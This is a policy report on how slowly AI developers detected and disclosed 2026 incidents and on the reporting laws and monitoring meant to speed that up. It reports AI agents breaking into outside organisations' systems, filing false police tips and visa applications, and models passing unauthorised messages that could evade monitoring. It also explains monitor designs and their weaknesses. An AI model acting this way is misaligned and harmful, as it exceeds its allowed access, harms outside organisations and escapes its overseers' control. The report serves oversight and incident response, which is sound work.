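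Six days after CISA published its account of the incident, it and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to publish contact details in a standard file on their websites, keep security reports separate from customer support, and acknowledge each report promptly, ideally within two to three business days. These measures cost little compared with sirens. Two or three days may be quick enough for a flaw that nobody else has noticed, but not for a leaked key, because anyone who finds it can try it immediately. Organisations that receive these reports therefore also need a way for urgent ones to reach someone who can act outside office hours.

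CISA also wasn't fully prepared to act once it knew about the leak. It had no plan for an incident involving public code or cloud accounts and had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys took longer than expected because its own systems were complex and connected to those of other organisations. If CISA had answered the first email, it would still have faced these problems but could have started work on them sooner.

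## What AI evaluations and monitoring detect, and how late

The developer of an AI model can learn in two ways that the model is dangerous. It can forecast harm that has not begun by running a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into a protected computer. It can also monitor the model while it is running to detect what it actually does. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acted on its most serious forecast within days, but it and other developers often took months to detect what their models had already done.

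### Forecasts tied to thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out in advance how the company will act on its forecasts, much as written triggers do for a dam. The framework dates from December 2023 and covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It requires the company to test a model before deploying it, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs.

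According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

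After a few days of testing a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day. It tightened Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own).

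On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model the company had placed there, about seven months after the first model it treated as "High". OpenAI still planned to release Astra soon, but at first only a small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI therefore acted 25 days before it had its final answer. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower threshold than "has reached", and the cost-loss rule supports using it here because the early measures delayed some research, whereas a misused or uncontrolled model could do far more harm. The two stages resemble the emergency classes at American nuclear plants, where a lower class calls for less burdensome measures.

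But a nuclear plant's triggers are mostly instrument readings, and a federal regulator reviews them. OpenAI's definition uses the words "many" and "hardened" without giving a number for either, and the company that wants to sell the model decides whether it qualifies. This time OpenAI declared that the model had reached the Critical level, which was the less convenient answer, but the release went ahead because the company also judged that its new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It had promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, which is some check on how it classifies the model but less on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

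### Tests that run out of range

One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. A perfect score means the model can do everything in the test, but it doesn't show how much more the model can do. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that a model has seen the answers during training.

It therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. The replacement was meant to measure skill with known flaws, but it also produced evidence of a more dangerous ability. In separate assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. Those results are more relevant to the Critical definition than the perfect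 score is.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already scored "at least 16 hours" by May 2026. The tasks cannot reliably show whether its true time horizon is 17 hours or 60, a difference that matters for planning safeguards.

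Expert forecasts have tended to lag behind AI progress, so they may not fill the gaps left by evaluations and monitoring. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent test results suggest the median expert in its AI survey substantially underestimates progress. An agency that planned its defences around the median forecast would probably start too late.

### What a model can do and what it will do

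An evaluation of a model's ability also leaves out most of the information needed to apply the cost-loss rule. The rule uses the probability of harm, which depends on who uses the model, what it can connect to and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

OpenAI tries to measure behaviour separately. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks with a tempting illicit shortcut available. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the shortcut in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. That is a large difference, but if there were 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A test built around one past incident may also be a poor predictor of the next.

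Rates far below 3% matter because developers run so many tests and training exercises. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). At that rate, a safety test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of catching an incident. The rate comes from runs whose supposedly sealed test environments could reach the internet, and it could differ under other conditions.

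The thresholds were also set for a different kind of event. OpenAI's Critical level concerns unknown flaws and well-protected targets, while Anthropic reported that its models got into the three organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had rated no earlier model Critical. Waiting for a Critical result would therefore have given none of these organisations any warning.

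### Monitoring and its false alarms

US federal guidance published in October 2026 defines a control incident, the kind of event monitoring should find, as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

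OpenAI monitors Astra with software that reads the model's actions and its "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. If the software detects a risky action, it can stop the task or call in the security team. OpenAI expects it to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), some users may be asked to review a flagged action before continuing.

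A low threshold makes sense when a false alarm only pauses a task, but it is harder to sustain when a person has to investigate every alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Over Anthropic's 141,000 runs, it would flag roughly 1,400 harmless runs and two or three real incidents, so about one flag in 500 would be genuine. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, and the same false-alarm rate would produce tens of millions of false alarms there.

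Developers can reduce the number of alarms people must read by first passing flagged runs to a second, more careful program. But whoever reads the remaining alarms needs the authority to stop a run. OpenAI did not use an early sign of trouble before the Hugging Face attack. According to a letter to Anthropic from US congressman Casar (2026), which cites OpenAI's own report, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication among the models in late May, but nobody escalated the finding. The attack began at least 41 days later. Strange messages between programs are weaker evidence than an attack, and many harmless things look strange in a laboratory, but six weeks was enough time to find out whether these messages were harmless.

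### Four clocks

The length of the delay in an AI incident depends on which two of these dates one compares: when the event happened, when the developer found it, when the developer told the affected party, and when it became public. The table gives all four dates for the main incidents of 2026, with the Australian case in Australian time.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Affected party told | Made public |
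|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–30 July | Two by 30 July | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Already knew | 16 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| 20 US visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | 8 October | 9 October |
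| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May, unconfirmed | Unclear | Unclear | About September, unconfirmed |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have gone public before the developer traced the incident to its own models. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026, and went public the next day. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. A victim's alertness therefore seems to have prompted much of the later detection.

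Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the best chronology for the Medicare portal, a public website with health statistics. It draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports the Philadelphia police's dates for the false tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it.

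Accounts differ on the year of the visa applications. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates both batches to 2026, which fits Hoefer's mention of May and August. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 applications to August 2025. The table uses 2026, which would mean the 19 applications came after Anthropic had begun looking for incidents. If 2025 is right, more than 400 days passed before officials heard of them.

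The dates give these lags, in days:

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to notice | From event to notice | From notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, earliest case | 84–120 | Unclear | 84 or more | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | 29 or more | 83 | 14 |
| Hugging Face | 7–9 | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| False police tip | 72 | 9 | 81 | 2 |
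| Visa application in May | Unclear | Unclear | 130–160 | 1 |
| Visa applications in August | Unclear | Unclear | 38–68 | 1 |

The ranges appear where a source gives only a month, or where a developer found an incident at an unspecified point during a review. Casar's "roughly three months" for Anthropic's three organisations fits the first row. Anthropic told at least two of them within a week of starting its review, and was still trying to reach the third when it published.

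### Why the published counts differ

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the best-known figure for the delay between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. The 84 days run from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In eastern Australia, the breach happened early on 19 June. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, when it was still 9 September in America, so the gap is 83 days on either country's calendar. A one-day difference hardly matters, but other differences are larger.

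Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say that OpenAI waited a month after finding the breach to tell the Australian government. The government went 83 days without knowing about the breach, and for at least 29 of those days OpenAI knew and did not tell it.

The police complained of a "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the false tip, but it took 81 days, which is closer to three months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, gives 72 days for this case and 84 for Medicare. Anthropic looks faster overall by these figures, but the 72 days end when Anthropic found the tip, while the 84 end when OpenAI sent its email. From event to notice, Anthropic took 81 days and OpenAI took 83, and Anthropic was faster only in the time between discovery and notice.

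The Gemini case has the widest gap. Fischer and Presta say Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. TechRadar counts roughly four months from a breach in May. The figures would agree if Google learned of the breach around July, but this is only a guess, because neither account says when Google found out.

### Where the time went

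Most of the delay came before the developer knew anything. Discovery took 72 of the 81 days (89%) in Philadelphia and up to 54 of the 83 days (65%) in Australia. Same-day notice from both companies would have helped, because the police would have heard 9 days sooner and the Australians about a month sooner. It would not have shortened the weeks before anyone looked at the records.

OpenAI's month of silence is harder to defend than the weeks before it. The company said afterwards that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The likely consequences support his view. Checking a mistaken notice would have taken the Australians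 a few hours, while each day of delay left open a flaw that someone else might find.

OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach in the same week that the company announced its concerns about Astra, or shortly before. The forecast about Astra became public within a day, but the breach did not become public for another six weeks. The forecast had a written threshold and a prepared response. It also suited OpenAI better to announce that it had built an unusually capable model than that one of its models had entered a government server.

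OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security problems, which was a proper channel but a poor one for an urgent message. Australian staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. They opened the email after 35.5 hours, on a Friday afternoon, and began validating the report on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September, 88 days after the breach, they confirmed the flaw, told the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline.

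A telephone call might have avoided the first day and a half of delay, and perhaps the weekend's as well. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal, had rated the incident as low impact, and it found no sign that anyone had taken patient records. That makes the slow reporting within the government easier to excuse than the unread email.

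The two-week gap between notice and publication was only partly OpenAI's choice. Services Australia's head of information security wanted the company to agree to publish only with both parties' consent. A victim often has good reason to want a flaw fixed before it becomes public. Other organisations with the same flaw would benefit from hearing sooner, but nobody in the exchange represented them.

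### Incidents that nobody found

The table contains only incidents that someone discovered, and the people best placed to notice them often didn't. Two of Anthropic's three victims said they had not detected the intrusion. Australia's government also missed the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Outsiders in these cases usually had no source of warning except the developer's records.

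This also makes the average detection lag look shorter than it is. An incident from July that takes 200 days to discover will not appear in any table before mid-January 2027, so the cases known by the end of 2026 leave out the slowest ones. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and anything it finds from that month will have taken most of a year to discover.

The figures are also biased in the other direction. Most of these discoveries came from searches of old records that began in July or later, so an incident in April could hardly have had a short lag. The figures show how long incidents stayed hidden before companies started looking, and they are a poor guide to how quickly a live monitor would catch the next one. They also leave out attempts that a monitor stopped before they reached anyone. If OpenAI's monitoring of Astra works, outsiders won't see most of its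 successes.

The number of incidents per million runs, together with the share that live monitoring caught, would be a better measure than a raw count of incidents. Without these figures, a company that searches hard and reports 20 incidents can look worse than one that searches little and reports two. Casar asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and complained that its reply did not answer the question. He also asked whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs of its test environments.

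Evidence can also be lost when discovery comes late. According to TechRadar, many organisations keep logs for about 90 days. An organisation with that policy would have had a week after OpenAI's September email before the relevant logs were deleted, and would have had no record of a visa application from May. In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. It had previously cut off access only for cybersecurity tests and some others it considered high-risk.

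## What AI developers must report, to whom and how fast

OpenAI probably broke no American reporting rule when it waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had entered a government website. Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. California has a reporting law, New York and Illinois have passed similar ones that take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has a rule for the most powerful models. All four mainly require reports of harm that has already happened, and the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did little harm of the kind these laws describe. The public learned of those break-ins from AI companies, the victims, government testers and independent researchers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank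 GovAI.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
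- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes a death or an injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

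The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The office must review what developers send. It may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't have to, and the list doesn't include the victim of an attack. From 2027 it must also give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

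According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can use the same online portal, but the office can choose whether to review their reports. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so the earliest report of an incident could sometimes be one that the office does not have to review.

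A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. That is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but define reportable incidents in essentially the same way as California, according to Fischer and Presta. Developers will therefore report the same few events sooner.

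A shorter deadline also helps less than it seems to, because it usually runs from when the developer discovers the incident. With a 72-hour limit for notifying victims, the Philadelphia police would have heard about the false tip only six days sooner, and Australia about the Medicare breach nearly four weeks sooner.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track "serious incidents" and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. A serious incident is one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that the term includes cybersecurity breaches.

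The AI Act has a separate reporting rule, Article 73, for high-risk uses of AI such as running critical infrastructure. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidelines for this rule because they assume that one system causes one harmful event. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", trading programs reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes, without any single program having to fail. A cyberattack can also consist of many small tasks that each look innocent. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which leaves time to correct the guidelines.

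### The legal status of the Hugging Face breach

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's text mostly supports them. The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require a death or an injury, and the attack caused neither. It also caused no harm close to the scale of a catastrophe.

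It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication among the models in late May, and such messages could be a way of avoiding monitoring. But the clause also requires deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and both are matters of judgement. The developer judges first, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't need to report.

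OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and the harm to property was arguably not serious. If the office finds that the attack was a serious incident, it will settle an important question about what companies must report. If it finds that the notice was voluntary, other companies may conclude that OpenAI brought the investigation on itself by reporting the attack.

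OpenAI's liability for the attack itself is also uncertain. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it's hard to say who did so when an agent acted uninstructed. California's law did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, but CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

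### Why definitions based on harm exclude early signals

If developers have to report an event only when someone is hurt, the report comes too late to protect that person and can only help protect others from a repeat of the same failure.

SB 53's 24-hour rule is meant for emergencies, but it has this problem too. It applies only to a "critical safety incident", and most events that qualify already involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. An agent might escape its developer's control and get into a hospital's computers, where it could switch off equipment at any moment. Until somebody is hurt, this would count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way the law specifies. Otherwise, the developer may have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone, even though the danger to life is imminent.

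Harm is also too rare for developers to learn much from it. If one in a thousand escapes by AI agents ended in a death, 30 escapes would have about a 3% chance of causing any deaths. An office that received only reports of deaths would probably receive none, but with reports of all 30 escapes it could compare how the agents got out and which safeguards stopped them.

Legislators still had reasons to define reportable incidents narrowly. A death is usually much easier to establish than alarming behaviour by an agent, and a narrow definition keeps out trivial reports. In 2025 legislators also had few real escapes to use as examples. But the same act states that prompt reports are essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", many of which its definition excludes. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have accepted his earlier,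 broader bill instead of vetoing it.

The act requires an annual review of some of its definitions, such as those that determine which models and companies it covers. The review doesn't have to include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to change that definition without being prompted by the review.

### Federal demands and voluntary practices

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. The Force coordinates the administration's AI policy, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Force called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step. TVN24's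 *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the Force also told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and warned that it would not tolerate late notices.

But the statement did not set penalties or explain how the government would enforce the demand. The meaning of "immediately" is unclear without a starting point, since Anthropic could not have disclosed the applications before it found them. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer.

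Michael's process could also affect what companies must report in California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. The state might then never receive the reports directly.

On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices cover near misses and control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions it wasn't instructed to take. Neither definition requires anyone to be hurt, so both include many signals that state laws leave out. The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face both look like control incidents.

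An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent follows a malicious instruction that someone hid in a web page, its action counts as instructed and does not make the event a control incident. Unlike a traditional cyber incident, which involves an attack on a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system itself. National Law Review lists examples outside computer security, such as moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

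TechRadar criticises this exclusion because organisations that agents attack need protection in both cases. A hospital with an agent in its network needs the same warning whether or not someone tricked the agent into going there. The exclusion does make sense for research into why agents exceed their limits on their own, since including ordinary hacking would confuse the results.

After an incident, the practices ask companies to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including parties that were not its final target, and to give those parties' security staff a timeline and transcripts. They should then meet their legal reporting duties, share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public where appropriate "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review expects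 the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If courts use them that way, ignoring them could count against a company in court even though they are voluntary.

The federal government plans more guidance, but it could take a long time. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its later report describes several problems that the reporting laws do not address. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can behave differently each time, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants also wanted common reporting formats and clearer contract terms on who must notify whom. NIST plans to update its main guide to handling incidents, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunctions, but MeriTalk notes that NIST has set no deadlines.

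### The channel between the United States and China

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The American announcement included a channel for AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether the channel is operating.

Such a channel between Washington and Beijing could be valuable if an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid or military network in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel would do little to shorten the delay if a developer took 72 days to discover an incident. The two governments would also need to agree on which events justify a call and who answers it at night.

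### A report is not a warning

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Reporting means formally notifying a designated authority, while sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments to learn from one another and prevent harm.

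A warning should let the people in danger act in time. A warning about the Medicare portal could have been two sentences long: "One of our agents got in through this flaw, and someone else could do the same. Please close it today." The people running the portal didn't need to know why the agent had done it. A report meant to help other developers prevent similar incidents does need that explanation, which may take weeks to establish.

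| Arrangement | What it covers | Deadline | Who hears | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | State authorities | Binding from the beginning of 2027 |
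| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office | Binding |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Affected organisations and the public; a federal process is being designed | No stated penalty |
| October practices | Control incidents and near misses | As early as feasible, for the public | Affected organisations, NIST and the NSA, and the public where appropriate | Voluntary |

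The binding rules require companies to report to government offices, but the arrangements for telling victims are voluntary or have no stated penalty. A state office could warn a victim itself, but SB 53 does not require it to. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have complied by reporting it to California without telling Australia.

Combining a warning and a report in one document can also delay the warning. A company that expects regulators to question every sentence has a reason to finish its investigation before sending anything. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring only a short description at first and letting the developer amend it later. Lawmakers could go further by requiring developers to send the affected organisation a brief notice within a day and the government a full report some weeks later.

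Some early signals appear before anyone knows who the victim will be, so the developer can't warn the victim. When OpenAI's team noticed the strange messages in May, it had no reason to call Hugging Face. If the team had filed a near-miss report then, someone outside it could still have asked what the messages were for.

### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

GovAI published seven recommendations for improving these rules on 18 September 2026:

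1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify which developer's agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
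7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Better identification of agents would help victims most directly. If Hugging Face could have recognised the attackers as OpenAI's agents, it could have called OpenAI instead of waiting for the company to trace them. Some evidence also supports sharing lessons, since news of the Hugging Face attack seems to have prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own three break-ins.

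One objection to a near-miss rule is the burden on companies. SB 53 applies only to very large models, partly to avoid burdening smaller firms behind the frontier, and a near-miss rule could have the same limits. Preserving evidence may be harder than writing reports, since an investigation can require model weights, prompts and records of everything an agent did. Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that these records may contain sensitive information. A fixed retention period and tight limits on access would reduce the privacy risk but not eliminate it.

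Over-reporting is a more serious problem for near misses than for break-ins, because almost any unexpected action might create a "foreseeable" risk. A company that fears a penalty could report thousands of such actions. By comparison, TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the true number is probably over 80. Even 80 reports in four months would be about 20 a month, which a small office could read. Regulators could prevent over-reporting by publishing examples of what to report and letting companies send minor cases as monthly totals.

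Companies also worry that their reports could incriminate them. Hoefer notes that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but unlike the 2022 cyber reporting law, it does not stop regulators from using them as evidence. Bonta's lawsuit makes this a practical concern, since the attorney general can receive the reports and also enforces the act. GovAI's proposed safe harbours are therefore worth trying, as long as they protect the report and not the conduct it describes.

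The fourth objection is that reports reveal weaknesses. An attacker could learn from an account of how an agent escaped, and could learn even more from how it entered a victim's system if the flaw is still open. Confidential reports reduce this danger, but an annual summary without the details may be too vague to help other developers. It would be safer to tell the victim first, give other developers the technical details once they can use them, and publish after the victim has fixed the flaw.

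California may adopt some of these ideas. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, published in November, proposes covering more incidents and cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, it would also let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, so officials could act on an urgent report themselves. The proposals need the legislature's approval to become binding, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

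In August, OpenAI proposed amending California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The duty would apply before any of these reporting deadlines begin. OpenAI would presumably benefit if its competitors had to pay for monitoring that it already does. The proposal is still a good one, because most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases came before the developer discovered the incident, when even a 48-hour reporting deadline would not have started.

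## Which lessons from hazard warning apply to AI

Borrowing a warning practice from dams or reactors makes sense only if AI has the features that make the practice work there, or a good substitute for them. Sirens, for example, work because the people at risk live close enough to hear them, but an AI agent can harm an organisation on another continent.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) compares AI with nuclear safety, pandemics and cybersecurity and finds three main differences. AI harms are harder to sort into categories, they may leave less time to respond, and governments can't spend decades learning from accidents. These differences matter much more for some practices than for others.

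### Practices that probably transfer

Nuclear emergency classes work because engineers can tie them to instrument readings. AI developers have a rough equivalent, since they can log an agent's commands and its connections to outside systems. Wording the triggers for a warning is harder. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what "loss of control" means. An engineer on the night shift can't apply that phrase, so triggers should describe events she can identify, such as an agent logging into another organisation's server.

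Delegated authority should work even better for AI than for reactors. A developer can usually pause an agent and resume it later, so there is little reason to make the duty engineer wait for a vice-president's approval. This applies only to agents on computers that the developer controls, because the engineer can't switch off a copy of the model that someone else is running.

A monitored contact point is harder to arrange for AI than for dams. A sheriff downstream of a dam can list everyone he needs to call, but an AI developer can't list every organisation its agents might reach. Each organisation therefore has to publish a contact address and make sure someone reads the messages. Small organisations such as dental practices won't staff an inbox at night, so developers also need a national cyber agency that answers the phone at any hour and can pass on a warning.

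Confidential reporting works in aviation partly because NASA can't punish pilots and removes their names from reports. An AI reporting office could also be set up without the power to punish, but anonymity would be difficult. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a description of an incident would often identify the company and perhaps the team, and the office would have to keep the reports themselves secret. Secret reports could still be valuable, because the incidents that policymakers and the public see may be only "the tip of the iceberg", as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns.

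Drills may transfer best, because they test the organisation without requiring a theory of the hazard. A developer could plant a fake intrusion in its logs and measure how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the run. A government could email a test notice to its own agencies. One such email would have shown that Services Australia checked its security inbox only once a day.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of drill, a "Robot Insurgency" scenario that the research organisation RAND ran four times with participants playing the senior members of the US National Security Council. Such exercises can expose gaps in national plans, but they begin with the president's advisers already assembled. At Oroville and Fukushima, much of the delay came before the information reached the person in charge.

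### An illustrative four-level scheme

The table illustrates what emergency classes for AI agents could look like. The deadlines are invented, and they run from when someone at the developer sees evidence that meets the trigger.

| Level | Trigger | Notice deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | A safeguard stops an agent from taking an uninstructed action beyond its limits | Monthly totals to a confidential reporting office | Keep the logs and check similar runs |
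| 2. Internal breach | An agent exceeds its limits inside the developer's systems, or agents exchange messages that nobody can explain | 72 hours to the reporting office | Pause the affected runs until someone finds the cause |
| 3. Outside breach | An agent acts on another organisation's systems without permission | 24 hours to that organisation, by phone and in writing; 72 hours to the government | Stop the run and cut internet access for similar ones; the affected organisation closes the way in |
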